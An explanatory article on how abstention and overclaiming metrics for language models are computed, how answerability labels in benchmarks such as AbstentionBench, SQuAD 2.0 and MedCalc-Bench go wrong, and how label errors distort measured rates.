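# Correcting abstention and overclaiming metrics for errors in answerability labels

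## What do abstention and overclaiming metrics measure, and what does an answerability label record?

When the available information does not settle a question, a language model can abstain, by saying that it does not know or that something is missing, or it can overclaim, by answering anyway. To measure these behaviors, researchers collect answerable and unanswerable questions and give each one an answerability label that records which kind it is. The label can differ from the question's true status, which is whether the question is answerable under the benchmark's stated rule. When it does, the scoring counts a good response as a mistake or a mistake as a good response.

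### Four outcomes, and the rates built on them

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, introduced SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that mixes ordinary questions about a paragraph with more than 50,000 that have no answer in it. One of their sample paragraphs lists American conservation measures, among them a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. Suppose a model reads it and then faces two questions. What did the 1937 treaty prohibit? The paragraph gives the answer. What was the treaty's name? The paragraph does not give it, though the Bald Eagle Protection Act sits close by as a tempting wrong answer. (The crowdworkers who wrote such questions had instructions to make sure that a plausible candidate was there.)

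Four outcomes are possible. If the model answers the first question, it does what a user wants, and a separate accuracy score measures whether the answer is correct. If it abstains on the first question, it is over-cautious. On the second question, abstaining is right, and answering "Bald Eagle Protection Act", or any other name, is an overclaim.

Over many questions the four outcomes fill a two-by-two table. These are invented results for one model on 200 questions of known true status:

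| | Model abstains | Model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unanswerable | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly answerable | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Abstention recall, a_U, is the share of truly unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. If it abstains on 80 of 100, a_U is 0.80. The overclaiming rate is the share of those questions it answers, 1 − a_U = 0.20. The over-abstention rate, a_A, is the share of truly answerable questions on which the model abstains, 0.10 in this example. The discrimination gap is the difference between the two abstention rates, a_U − a_A = 0.70. The gap would be about zero for a model that abstained at random on 30% of all questions, and zero for one that always or never abstained.

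Published results also commonly report abstention precision and F1. Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, here 80 of 90, or 0.89. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.84. Both depend on the mix of questions as well as on the model. If there were 900 answerable questions instead of 100, the same model would abstain on 90 of them. Precision would drop to 80 of 170, or 0.47, and F1 to 0.59, while a_U, a_A and the gap would not change. F1 can also be fairly high for a model that never answers, which would score 0.67 on the original 200 questions.

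Recall alone makes models look even better. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions on Arctic science in two versions, one with the correct option present and one with a wrong option in its place. Both versions included an explicit option to abstain. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions when the correct answer was present and on 11.1 percentage points more when it was absent. Its recall of about 74% was the highest of the eight. Its discrimination gap was also the highest, but it was only 0.11, compared with an average of 0.05. Most of Astra's recall therefore reflects a general tendency to abstain, whatever the options are.

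Papers use different names for these metrics and, less visibly, different denominators. Wilcox and colleagues call over-abstention "false abstention" and overclaiming "false commitment", which are differences only in name. But the "abstention recall" in their summary metrics follows an earlier survey and divides correct abstentions by correct abstentions plus all wrong answers, including wrong answers to answerable questions. If the invented model above got 5 of its 90 answers to answerable questions wrong, its recall by that definition would be 80/105, or 0.76, instead of 0.80. Here abstention recall always means a_U.

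A high over-abstention rate (a_A) isn't necessarily a fault either. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes questions that lack necessary information from questions that a model lacks the knowledge or skill to answer. It tested 18 models, without web search, on hard factual questions that normally require it, and accuracy ranged from 0.7% to 32.3%. A model that abstained on most of these questions would be behaving honestly, but its a_A would be very high because all of them are answerable in principle. a_A measures how often a model declines questions that somebody could answer, and it indicates excessive caution only when the model could have answered them too.

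### Where the labels come from

The running example from here on is AbstentionBench (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions in total. Each item has a prompt, a yes/no label for "should abstain" and, for most answerable questions, a reference answer. A "yes" label covers six situations: nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, the answer may have changed since the model's training, the answer depends on personal viewpoint, the context lacks a needed detail, or the user's intent is unclear. The benchmark's headline score is recall, because precision was generally high. The best model tested had an average recall of 0.71.

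Some of the benchmark's labels depend on human judgement. In SQuAD 2.0, one of its 20 datasets, the label depends on whether the crowdworker intended to write an answerable question. Similarly, a question about a computer-science paper is labelled "should abstain" if the paper does not contain the answer.

Other labels come from editing a question. For three mathematics and science datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues used a text-matching rule to find questions preceded by some context. They kept each original as answerable, then made a copy without the context and labelled it unanswerable. This label records that the edit took place, and nobody has to read the edited question to assign it. They also labelled questions about current affairs mechanically, by comparing the October and December 2024 versions of a regularly updated dataset and marking a question "should abstain" if its answer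 had changed in between.

Outside AbstentionBench, a third labeling method is common for systems that search a collection of documents and then answer from the results. Each system gives its model different documents, so answerability has to be determined separately for each one, which is not feasible by hand. Instead, the context is labeled insufficient if the search returned none of the documents that the benchmark lists as relevant. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) gives an example in which this label is wrong. A user asks why glucose meters do not react to other sugars, and the search returns a passage that answers the question by explaining that the meter's enzyme is specific to D-glucose, but the benchmark lists that document as irrelevant. A correct answer is therefore graded as overclaiming and an abstention as correct, whereas a label based on reading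 the passage would reverse both grades.

Another language model can also do the reading. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro accurately labels whether a context is sufficient to answer a question, based on 115 examples with trusted labels. Kochergin and Konovalov let their labelling models answer "partial" as well as yes or no, but excluded the partial cases from their yes/no scores. A benchmark with a single binary label cannot record partial cases as a separate category.

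### Three things that go by the name of noise

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, audited AbstentionBench's labels and found many hard to defend. The next section covers how often labels are wrong, but it matters first that the paper's examples are of more than one kind.

Some answerability labels are wrong. One SQuAD question asks how many network technologies existed before 1973, and it is labeled "unanswerable" even though the accompanying paragraph gives the number as about twenty. The dataset has a clear rule that answerability depends on the paragraph alone, so the question has a correct label that a careful reader can determine.

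Informed people disagree about how to label other questions. Li and colleagues object to a label that calls for abstention on how new deep-sea technology will affect marine archaeology, since a sensible model would offer an analysis. They may be right, but someone who reads the question as asking about an unknown future also has a case for abstention, and it is not obvious that more careful relabelling would resolve the disagreement.

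In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate labelling errors from real disagreement on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a reason for every label. At least a month later they judged all the reasons, including their own, without names attached. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still stood by their own reason. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the self-rejected labels were removed. The items still had 1.5 labels on average, so part of the disagreement was error and a good part was not. The distinction is not sharp, since in one case an annotator withdrew a label whose explanation two of the other three found sensible. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), training and clearer guidelines can reduce errors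 but cannot remove disagreement that comes from real ambiguity.

The rule leaves the status of some questions undefined, usually because it doesn't specify whether outside knowledge is allowed. The paragraph doesn't name the 1937 treaty, but a historian of whaling could, so the question is answerable only if outside knowledge is allowed. SQuAD's instructions specify whether it is. In alcuna, an AbstentionBench dataset about real and invented species, the label requires abstention if a needed property is missing from the prompt, but Li and colleagues point out that the prompt itself instructs the model to draw on its biological knowledge. In moral_choice, a set of ethical dilemmas, the label for ambiguous cases requires abstention, but the prompt allows only A or B as a reply. Kirichenko and colleagues were aware of the problem and left out a version of Natural Questions, a set of web search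 queries, because many of the supposedly unanswerable ones needed no context.

There is a true value to recover only when a label is wrong. When informed people disagree about the label, benchmark designers can report the split or adopt the majority view as a convention, but further checking cannot show that the majority view is correct. When the labeling rule is undefined, someone has to finish writing it before the label can be checked.

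### Misreading the response

An answerability label describes the question. A separate error can occur when classifying the model's response as an abstention or not. In the Arctic test this classification is trivial because the model picks an option. In AbstentionBench the model replies in free text, and caveats, expressions of doubt and partial answers can count as abstentions, as well as "I don't know". A second language model, the judge, reads each response and returns yes or no.

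To check their judge against people, Kirichenko and colleagues drew 300 pairs of prompts and responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, balancing the sample to include likely successes and likely mistakes of both kinds. Three annotators marked each response as a full abstention, a partial one or none, and discussed every case on which they were not unanimous. The researchers used half of the pairs to tune the judge and half for the final test. The judge they chose, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with the human verdict 88% of the time, give or take roughly five points given the test's 150 or so pairs. It caught 83% of the real abstentions, and 86% of the responses it called abstentions were abstentions. Two larger models had almost the same accuracy, but they missed about a quarter of abstentions and raised fewer false alarms.

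That exercise validates the judge but not the question labels, because the annotators decided whether a response abstained, not whether it should have. Li and colleagues, who read the paper and the benchmark's code, found no report of a separate check on the labels. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes a run of AbstentionBench with a newer judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but changing the judge affects only the judge error and leaves any label error in place. The two errors may not be independent in the original set-up. The judge's prompt includes the question's label, with a warning that it can be noisy, so a wrong label could change how the judge classifies a borderline response.

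### Describing how wrong a label is

The terms medicine uses for imperfect yes/no tests also apply to the answerability label if we treat it as a test for unanswerability. The label's sensitivity is the share of truly unanswerable questions that it marks unanswerable. Its specificity is the share of truly answerable questions that it marks answerable. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 1 for a perfect label and 0 for one that carries no information. The same terms apply to a judge, with real abstentions in place of unanswerable questions. They also apply to the tested model, whose sensitivity is a_U and whose specificity is 1 − a_A, so the discrimination gap is the model's Youden's J.

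A benchmark's user usually wants to know how far to trust a given label, which is measured by the label's predictive value. v_U is the share of questions labelled unanswerable that really are unanswerable, and v_A is the share of questions labelled answerable that really are answerable. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, warns that people often confuse predictive values with sensitivity and specificity. He argues that sensitivity and specificity describe a test against a reference standard, while predictive values are more informative when the test is in actual use. Predictive values can differ greatly from sensitivity and specificity. If a label's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, v_U is 0.90 in a set of 500 unanswerable and 500 answerable questions. In a set of 100 unanswerable and 900 answerable questions, the label correctly marks 90 questions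 as unanswerable and wrongly marks another 90, so v_U is 0.50 and v_A is 0.99. J is 0.80 in both sets.

A description of label error should include how many labels are wrong and whether the errors are related to the tested model's behaviour. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* calls an error non-differential if it is independent of the outcome under study and differential if it depends on that outcome, as when ill people remember their past diet differently from healthy people. For a benchmark, the outcome is the model's decision to answer or abstain. Label error is non-differential if, among questions with the same true status, the model abstains as often on mislabelled questions as on correctly labelled ones, and differential if the rates differ.

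Suppose that 10 out of 100 truly answerable questions are labelled "unanswerable", and that a model abstains on 10 of the 100. If the bad labels came from random spreadsheet errors, about one of those abstentions should fall on a mislabelled question. If they came from annotators who missed answers buried in long paragraphs, the model may well have missed those answers too, and perhaps seven of the ten abstentions will fall on mislabelled questions. A second model that reads long paragraphs better might find all ten buried answers and abstain on none of the mislabelled questions. The kind of error therefore depends on the model as well as the labels, and has to be established for each model.

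## How often are answerability labels wrong, and why?

Estimating the error rate of answerability labels requires drawing questions at random and reading each one closely enough to determine whether it is answerable. Few published audits do this. Some auditors read only the questions that models got wrong, so they miss errors elsewhere and their count is a lower bound. Others mostly count the labels that models contradict, which are only suspected errors. Published figures range from under 1% to over 50%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the auditors counted.

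### Four models against the label

Li and colleagues found that abstention scores on AbstentionBench barely improved as their models grew from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and they suspected that bad labels were part of the reason. They ran four of their own models, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on 35,641 of the benchmark's questions and flagged each question on which all four contradicted the label, either by answering when the label was "should abstain" or by abstaining when the label was answerable. The counts for the 20 subsets add up to 3,821 flagged questions, or 10.7%.

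The flags are very unevenly spread. These are some of the subsets:

| Subset | Questions | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| moral_choice (ethical dilemmas) | 1,367 | 445 | 32.6% |
| mediq (medical cases) | 2,807 | 913 | 32.5% |
| known_unknown_questions | 3,247 | 560 | 17.2% |
| mmlu_history_abstain | 78 | 13 | 16.7% |
| alcuna (real and invented species) | 3,500 | 532 | 15.2% |
| squad2 | 3,500 | 389 | 11.1% |
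| musique (questions that combine several passages) | 3,264 | 239 | 7.3% |
| gsm8k_abstain (school arithmetic) | 2,421 | 21 | 0.9% |

The top two subsets hold about 12% of the questions and over a third of the flags.

### Why some labels are hard to defend

Li and colleagues then read the benchmark's code and the papers behind the worst subsets. In mediq, they found that some deletions leave enough information to answer the question. To make a medical question unanswerable, the benchmark cuts the patient's history down to its first sentence but keeps the answer options. In one case, the remaining sentence describes a 65-year-old woman with newly diagnosed breast cancer, and the question asks which operation removes the entire breast. One option is mastectomy, and anyone who knows the word can answer without the history, yet the benchmark labels the question unanswerable.

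The history subset has the same defect. One question there asks what Xuanzang is known for, and an option mentions the study and retrieval of Buddhist texts from India. Kirichenko and colleagues applied the same kind of deletion to school arithmetic, where the share of flags is only 0.9%. The difference makes sense because a reader can't use background knowledge to recover the numbers deleted from a word problem, but may already know the facts needed to answer a history question.

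The moral_choice prompt requires an answer of A or B and forbids openings such as "I cannot", so a model can match a "should abstain" label only by disobeying the prompt. One question asks whether to help a friend unload a van full of stolen art. All four models chose the answer of refusing to help, which counts as an overclaim because the question is labeled "should abstain".

The paper's alcuna example is a poor illustration of the complaint that the prompt invites outside knowledge. The prompt describes an invented species, Muraenthidae, as unicellular, but all four models answered "multicellular" because the name suggests an eel. The prompt appears to state the property, so the dispute is over which answer is correct, not whether the question has one.

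Other subsets inherited their labels from older datasets. In known_unknown_questions, some open-ended questions that deserve a discussion are labeled "should abstain", while some badly underspecified factual questions are labeled answerable and given one narrow reference answer. In squad2, crowdworkers sometimes reworded a question to make it unanswerable, but the paragraph still contained the answer.

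Only some of this is strictly label error, because a careful reader can correct the mastectomy label but not the labels in moral_choice or on open-ended questions. So even if a reader upheld all 3,821 flags, 10.7% would not be the rate of wrong answerability labels.

### Shared mistakes leave the same trace

A reader would not agree with every flag. Li and colleagues describe a flag as a reason to check a label manually, not as proof that the label is wrong. They print one example for each of six subsets but do not report how many flagged labels turned out to be wrong.

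They tested every model with a normal prompt and with one that explicitly invites abstention. Even with the second prompt, the 14-billion-parameter model abstained on only about 1,300 questions labelled answerable, so at least 2,500 of the flags, roughly two thirds, must be questions labelled "should abstain" that all four models answered. Wrong labels could explain this pattern, but so could correct labels and four overconfident models, and the benchmark is meant to detect overconfidence.

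All four models will inevitably answer some of the same questions that they should abstain on. With the normal prompt, each model abstained on about half of the questions labelled "should abstain". If every label were correct and the models' errors were independent, all four would still answer about 6% of those questions, or about 900.

The four models' mistakes are surely related, which raises the number. Three of the models belong to the Qwen3 family, and all four went through the same training to compare pairs of worked solutions. Li and colleagues call the four "substantially different", but they differ mainly in size. Agreement among models from several developers would have been stronger evidence, though even a unanimous group can be wrong. The software that classifies responses as abstentions could also have misread all four replies in the same way.

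The screen also misses errors, because it doesn't flag a wrong label if even one of the four models happens to match it. The 10.7% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the error rate. The flagged labels are only suspected errors, and the screen is most useful for choosing which questions to read first.

Li and colleagues' second sign of trouble is that the four models' F1 scores lie close together within most subsets. They take this to mean that the dataset determines the score more than the model does. But similar models also get similar scores on good labels. The gsm8k_abstain subset has hardly any flags, and its scores form one of the tightest clusters, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

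### Rescoring without the two worst subsets

To see how much the suspect labels matter, Li and colleagues removed moral_choice and mediq and rescored five versions of their 14-billion-parameter model on the other 31,750 questions. They report that F1 rose by 3.0 to 9.0 points and that recall differed more between versions. They conclude that label noise had been making the training methods look more alike than they were.

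The F1 range conflicts with the paper's main results. For the best version with the prompt that invites abstention, the audit lists an original F1 of about 69.0, which makes the new score of 78.1 look like a gain of nine points. The main results list 73.4 for the same version and prompt, which is very likely right because it matches the listed precision of 88.9% and recall of 62.5%. Measured against the main results, all ten gains (five versions with two prompts each) are between 4.7 and 5.3 points.

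The table compares the best version, which had the special training, with the worst, which had only the standard training.

| | Inviting prompt, all subsets | Inviting prompt, two removed | Normal prompt, all subsets | Normal prompt, two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best version, F1 | 73.4 | 78.1 | 66.4 | 71.6 |
| Worst version, F1 | 64.7 | 69.9 | 60.8 | 66.0 |
| F1 gap | 8.7 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
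| Best version, recall | 62.5 | 70.1 | 51.8 | 58.6 |
| Worst version, recall | 49.9 | 56.4 | 45.2 | 51.3 |
| Recall gap | 12.6 | 13.7 | 6.6 | 7.3 |

The F1 gap did not widen with either prompt, and the five versions kept the same order. Only the recall gap grew, by 1.1 and 0.7 points, and a smaller denominator alone can explain that. If two models abstain on 600 and 500 of 1,000 questions labelled unanswerable, their recall is 60% and 50%. Removing 120 questions on which neither model abstains raises recall to 600/880 and 500/880, or 68% and 57%, and the gap grows from 10 points to 11.4. In the real data, every version's recall rose by 12% to 14% of its former value, as it would after this kind of removal.

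Removing the subsets where models most often contradict the labels is bound to raise the scores, whether the labels were wrong or the models were overclaiming on correct ones. Bad labels may well be compressing the differences, but rescoring without those subsets is weak evidence for it. A better test would keep the questions, correct the labels that a careful reader finds wrong, and score the models again.

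### SQuAD 2.0: 7% or 34%?

SQuAD 2.0's 7% error rate comes from a random sample of 100 questions labelled unanswerable in the development set. Rajpurkar and colleagues drew the sample to classify the tricks that crowdworkers had used, such as inserting a negation (9%) or swapping a name or number (21%), and found that seven of the questions had an answer in the paragraph.

The 7% error rate applies only to the "unanswerable" label. It puts that label's predictive value, v_U, at 0.93 and gives no information about v_A. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 14%. The rate was measured after Rajpurkar and colleagues had discarded the work of anyone who wrote 25 or fewer questions for an article, many of whom had misunderstood the task.

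The 7% estimate allows a rough check on the four-model screen. If AbstentionBench's 3,500 squad2 questions are split evenly, like the development set, about 1,750 are labelled "unanswerable". About 120 of those labels would be wrong at 7%, and about 240 at the top of the interval. The screen flagged 389, so a large part of its flags fell on correct labels, unless the answerable half is also badly labelled or Rajpurkar and colleagues overlooked many answers.

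The measured error rate also depends on how carefully people read the questions. In *AGent*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) automatically created unanswerable questions by pairing existing questions with other, similar paragraphs. Three experts each read 100 of these questions from SQuAD and 100 from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions draw on more than one paragraph, with 20 answerable questions mixed into each set. When the experts first read the questions independently, the error rates were 10% for SQuAD and 9% for HotpotQA. The rates fell to 6% and 5% after they saw one another's reasons for the disputed cases, so nearly half of the apparent errors were the readers' own mistakes. Tran and colleagues note that the final rates are slightly below SQuAD 2.0's, but samples of about 100 questions are too small for that difference to be meaningful.

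A much larger figure comes from Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They set out to build "platinum" benchmarks, clean enough for a perfect model to score 100%, from 15 older ones. They gave each question to several leading models, and a person inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They discarded 86 of 250 questions from SQuAD 2.0 as badly written and kept the other 164, correcting the answers to 4 of them. The discarded share is 34%, somewhat more than the "up to 30%" in the paper's text.

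Vendrow and colleagues point out that this count of flawed questions is a lower bound, because nobody inspected the questions on which every model agreed with the benchmark. It is also not an error rate for answerability labels, because they discarded questions for being ambiguous, nonsensical or so open-ended that nobody could list all the acceptable answers. A crowdworker created one of these, "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", by changing "is" to "isn't". It is a bad question, but "unanswerable" is a reasonable label for it. The 4 corrected questions are closer to label errors in the strict sense, though some may have had a wrong answer rather than a wrong answerability label.

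The 7% and 34% figures are consistent, because a benchmark can have mostly correct answerability labels and still contain many questions that are of little use for evaluating a model. On this sample, the average number of errors per model fell from 56 to 10 after the revision.

### Questions that everyone assumed had an answer

In SQuAD 2.0, the known errors are answerable questions labeled "unanswerable". MedCalc-Bench has the opposite problem, unanswerable questions treated as answerable. It asks models to compute a standard medical score, such as a measure of kidney function, from a patient's notes. Its makers had GPT-4 extract the relevant values from the notes and used scripts to compute the score. This procedure produced an answer for every question, so the benchmark in effect labels all of them answerable.

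Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, recomputed the answers to all 1,047 test questions. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search and code execution, hid the original answers from it, and told it to reply "unknown" if the notes lacked something essential. They ran it five times on each question and accepted a new answer if at least four runs agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth was close. Of the 887 questions that met this standard, 66 (7.4%) had the answer "unknown". One question, for example, called for a correction that applies to patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. Another 220 questions had a numerical answer that differed from the original by more than 5%, which is a different kind of error.

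The 7.4% is an estimate from a majority vote over five runs of a single model. The runs share the model's misreadings, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, and the vote does not remove them. Physicians checked 50 of the 286 disputed questions, one physician per question. Their answers matched the new label in 37 cases and the original in 10. Ye and colleagues do not report these results separately for the "unknown" labels. If the physicians' answers matched the new label at the same 74% rate for those, they would match it in about 49 of the 66 cases.

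The 160 questions without a confident answer add more uncertainty. Even if all 66 "unknown" labels are correct, the share of test questions with no valid answer could range from 6%, if all 160 have an answer, to 22%, if none do. Some of the 160 may be neither clearly answerable nor clearly unanswerable, because they have several defensible answers. The physicians noted that many case histories cover weeks or months, while the question doesn't say which moment to score. Rules also change. An older guideline converts high doses of methadone with a factor of 12, and the current one uses 4.7.

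### Labels from a model that reads the context

In *Sufficient Context*, the Gemini 1.5 Pro autorater labelled 93% of the 115 trusted examples correctly. The published precision and recall imply that 62 contexts were sufficient and 53 were not, and that the model made four mistakes in each group. If its output is used as an answerability label, v_A is 58/62 (0.94), v_U is 49/53 (0.92), and Youden's J is 0.86. These are proper error rates, but the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the overall error rate is about 4% to 13%.

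A cruder method checks whether the known correct answer appears in the text. It labeled 81% of the same 115 examples correctly. It mislabeled 15 sufficient contexts as insufficient, which made up a quarter of its "insufficient" labels, and 7 insufficient contexts as sufficient.

The autorater's accuracy on those 115 examples may not carry over to other data. It rated the context insufficient for 277 (55.4%) of 500 questions from the answerable part of MuSiQue. At its error rate on the test examples, it would have wrongly rejected only about 32, even if every context had been sufficient. Either most of MuSiQue's "answerable" labels are wrong, or the autorater is much less accurate on questions that combine facts from several passages. The test examples came from four other collections, so they can't show which explanation is right.

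Part of the disagreement probably comes from the paper's definition, which does not allow a reader to infer connections that the text leaves unstated. For example, one question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text describes that title as a video game and mentions that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but it never links the two. The autorater labeled the text insufficient, but most people would answer without hesitation.

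The definition can also be more lenient than a benchmark's. If someone asks what sport Mia plays, and the text mentions one Mia who plays basketball and another who plays volleyball, the context counts as sufficient because it covers both readings. In AbstentionBench, unclear intent is a reason to abstain. The 55.4% is therefore a reason to suspect MuSiQue's labels, but it is weaker evidence of label errors than the four-model screen's 7.3%, because the autorater may have been following a different rule.

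### Which way the errors run

The direction of the errors depends mostly on how the labels were made.

| Source of the label | Main error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes a question to have no answer | Answerable question labelled unanswerable | 7 of 100 (Rajpurkar and colleagues) |
| Software deletes the context | Answerable question labelled unanswerable | Suspicion only: 0.9% to 32.5% flagged (Li and colleagues) |
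| Software pairs a question with another passage | Answerable question labelled unanswerable | 5% to 6% (Tran and colleagues) |
| Software looks for the known answer in the text | Mostly answerable question labelled unanswerable | 15 errors against 7 (*Sufficient Context*) |
| The benchmark assumes that every question has an answer | Unanswerable question labelled answerable | About 66 of 887, by one model's votes (Ye and colleagues) |
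| A model reads the question and the context | Both, about equally | 4 errors each way (*Sufficient Context*) |

Questions are often wrongly labeled "unanswerable" because that label is hard to verify. An annotator can usually justify an "answerable" label by pointing to the answer, but justifying an "unanswerable" label means ruling out an answer from any sentence in the text, any reasonable inference and, if the labeling rule allows it, anything a reader might already know. Deleting or replacing a passage does not rule out all of these, and neither does an incomplete list of relevant documents.

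MedCalc-Bench labelled some unanswerable questions as answerable because its scripts returned a number whether or not the notes supported one, and nobody had to identify the supporting evidence. Any benchmark that takes its answerable questions from an older dataset without rereading them risks the same error. The audits of SQuAD 2.0 and *AGent* would not have caught these mislabelled questions, since both estimated errors only among questions labelled unanswerable.

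AbstentionBench's labels come from several of these methods, so v_U and v_A probably differ a good deal between its subsets. SQuAD's 7% can't be used as the error rate for mediq, because a different procedure produced mediq's labels. Nobody has published a count of mediq's label errors based on careful reading.

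## What do random label errors do to the measured rates?

Benchmarks have to calculate abstention and overclaiming rates from the labels, because nobody knows the true status of every question. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), for instance, tests medical reasoning over patient records, and its "over-commitment rate" is the share of cases labelled indeterminate that the system still answers yes or no. If some labels are wrong, each labelled group contains questions that belong in the other, and each measured rate is a blend of the model's two true rates. The blend is easy to calculate if the label error is non-differential, meaning that the model abstains on mislabelled questions at its usual rate for their true status.

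### How the two groups mix

Suppose 90% of a benchmark's "unanswerable" labels (v_U = 0.90) and 95% of its "answerable" labels (v_A = 0.95) are correct. A careful model abstains on 90% of truly unanswerable questions and 4% of truly answerable ones. An overconfident model abstains on 40% and 2%, respectively.

Of every 100 questions labelled unanswerable, 90 really are, and the careful model abstains on 81 of them. The other 10 have an answer, and the model abstains on 4% of those, an average of 0.4 questions. Its measured abstention recall is therefore 81.4%, although its true recall is 90%. Of every 100 questions labelled answerable, 95 really are and 5 are not. The model abstains on an average of 3.8 of the 95 and 4.5 of the 5, so its measured over-abstention rate is 8.3%, about twice the true 4%.

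In general:

measured abstention on questions labelled unanswerable = v_U·a_U + (1 − v_U)·a_A

measured abstention on questions labelled answerable = v_A·a_A + (1 − v_A)·a_U

To get the measured discrimination gap, subtract the second equation from the first. The terms in a_U add up to (v_U + v_A − 1)·a_U and the terms in a_A to −(v_U + v_A − 1)·a_A, so:

measured gap = (v_U + v_A − 1)·(a_U − a_A)

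The attenuation factor, v_U + v_A − 1, is 0.85 here. These are the results for both models:

| | Careful, true | Careful, measured | Overconfident, true | Overconfident, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | 90% | 81.4% | 40% | 36.2% |
| Overclaiming rate | 10% | 18.6% | 60% | 63.8% |
| Over-abstention rate | 4% | 8.3% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Discrimination gap | 86 points | 73.1 points | 38 points | 32.3 points |

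The careful model's lead in the gap shrinks from 48 points to 40.8. Li and colleagues suspected this kind of compression in AbstentionBench. Overclaiming is distorted even more if we compare the models by ratio, since the overconfident model overclaims six times as often as the careful one but appears to do so only 3.4 times as often.

The factor depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every model on the same test. Random errors therefore preserve the order of the gaps and the ratio between any two of them (86/38 and 73.1/32.3 are both 2.26), apart from chance variation in a finite set of questions. Rankings can change when the errors are differential, which the next section covers. If v_U + v_A = 1, the measured gap is zero for every model, because the two labelled groups contain the same mix of questions.

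The same algebra is well known in machine learning. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, start from the same two mixtures, with 1 − v_U and 1 − v_A as their noise parameters. They prove that label errors multiply the distance between 50% and the average of a classifier's two error rates by this factor. For the careful model, the average of overclaiming and over-abstention rises from 7% to about 13.5%. They also prove that, among weighted sums of the two error rates, only this average and its multiples keep such a simple relation to their true values under every pattern of label error.

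Random label errors don't scale F1 by a constant factor either. With 100 questions under each label, the careful model's F1 falls from 0.93 to 0.86 and the overconfident model's from 0.56 to 0.52. The difference between their F1 scores shrinks by about 6%, compared with 15% for the gap. The 6% figure would change with a different mix of questions.

In fairness research, this shrinking makes a system look fairer than it is. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, consider classifiers that should treat two groups alike, such as men and women applying for a loan. Random errors in the records of who belongs to which group shrink the measured difference in treatment by the same factor. They correct for this by tightening the limit on the difference by that factor. With a factor of 0.85, a limit of 10 points on the true difference becomes a limit of 8.5 points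 on the measured one.

### Why the careful model looks too reluctant

Rearranging the two equations separates the true rates from the distortion:

measured abstention recall = a_U − (1 − v_U)·(a_U − a_A)

measured over-abstention rate = a_A + (1 − v_A)·(a_U − a_A)

Both distortions are proportional to the difference between the model's abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions, so label errors distort the results more for a model that is better at telling the two apart. Measured recall falls by 8.6 points for the careful model and 3.8 for the overconfident one, while measured over-abstention rises by 4.3 and 1.9 points, respectively. If a model abstains on 30% of all questions regardless of answerability, its measured abstention rate is still 30% in both groups, however bad the labels are.

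Measured over-abstention rises because five in every 100 questions labelled answerable are actually unanswerable. The careful model correctly abstains on 4.5 of these five, but the scoring counts those abstentions as excessive caution, and they make up more than half of the model's measured over-abstention. The overconfident model abstains on only two of the five, and its three overclaims count as proper answers. A true difference of 2 points in over-abstention between the models therefore looks like 4.4 points.

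A developer who wanted to cut that 8.3% might train the model to answer more readily. But even a model that never abstained on an answerable question would have a measured rate of 4.5% if it still abstained on 90% of the unanswerable ones. It could get below that only by abstaining on fewer unanswerable questions, which means overclaiming more.

A perfect model, which abstains on every unanswerable question and answers all the others, would have measured rates of 5% over-abstention and 10% overclaiming on this benchmark. Its measured gap would be 85 points. If a model had a measured gap well above 85 points on a large set of questions, it would probably be repeating the label errors, for instance because it had seen the labels in training.

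In medicine, such a ceiling can determine whether a test gets approved. McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, simulated trials of a perfect diagnostic test. When 5% of the diagnoses used for comparison were wrong, a trial that required 99% sensitivity or specificity had a more than 99.999% chance of rejecting the perfect test. An absolute target for a model, such as "under 3% over-abstention", has the same weakness unless whoever sets it knows v_A.

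Each measured rate depends on the predictive value of only one label, so label errors in one direction distort only one rate. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a hypothetical example in which a fifth of the patients have typhoid, and the reference test misses half of these cases but never gives a false alarm. Everyone with a positive reference result is ill, so the new test's sensitivity is correctly measured as 80%. One in nine patients with a negative reference result is also ill, so the new test's specificity appears to be 82.2%, when the other figures imply a true value of 90%.

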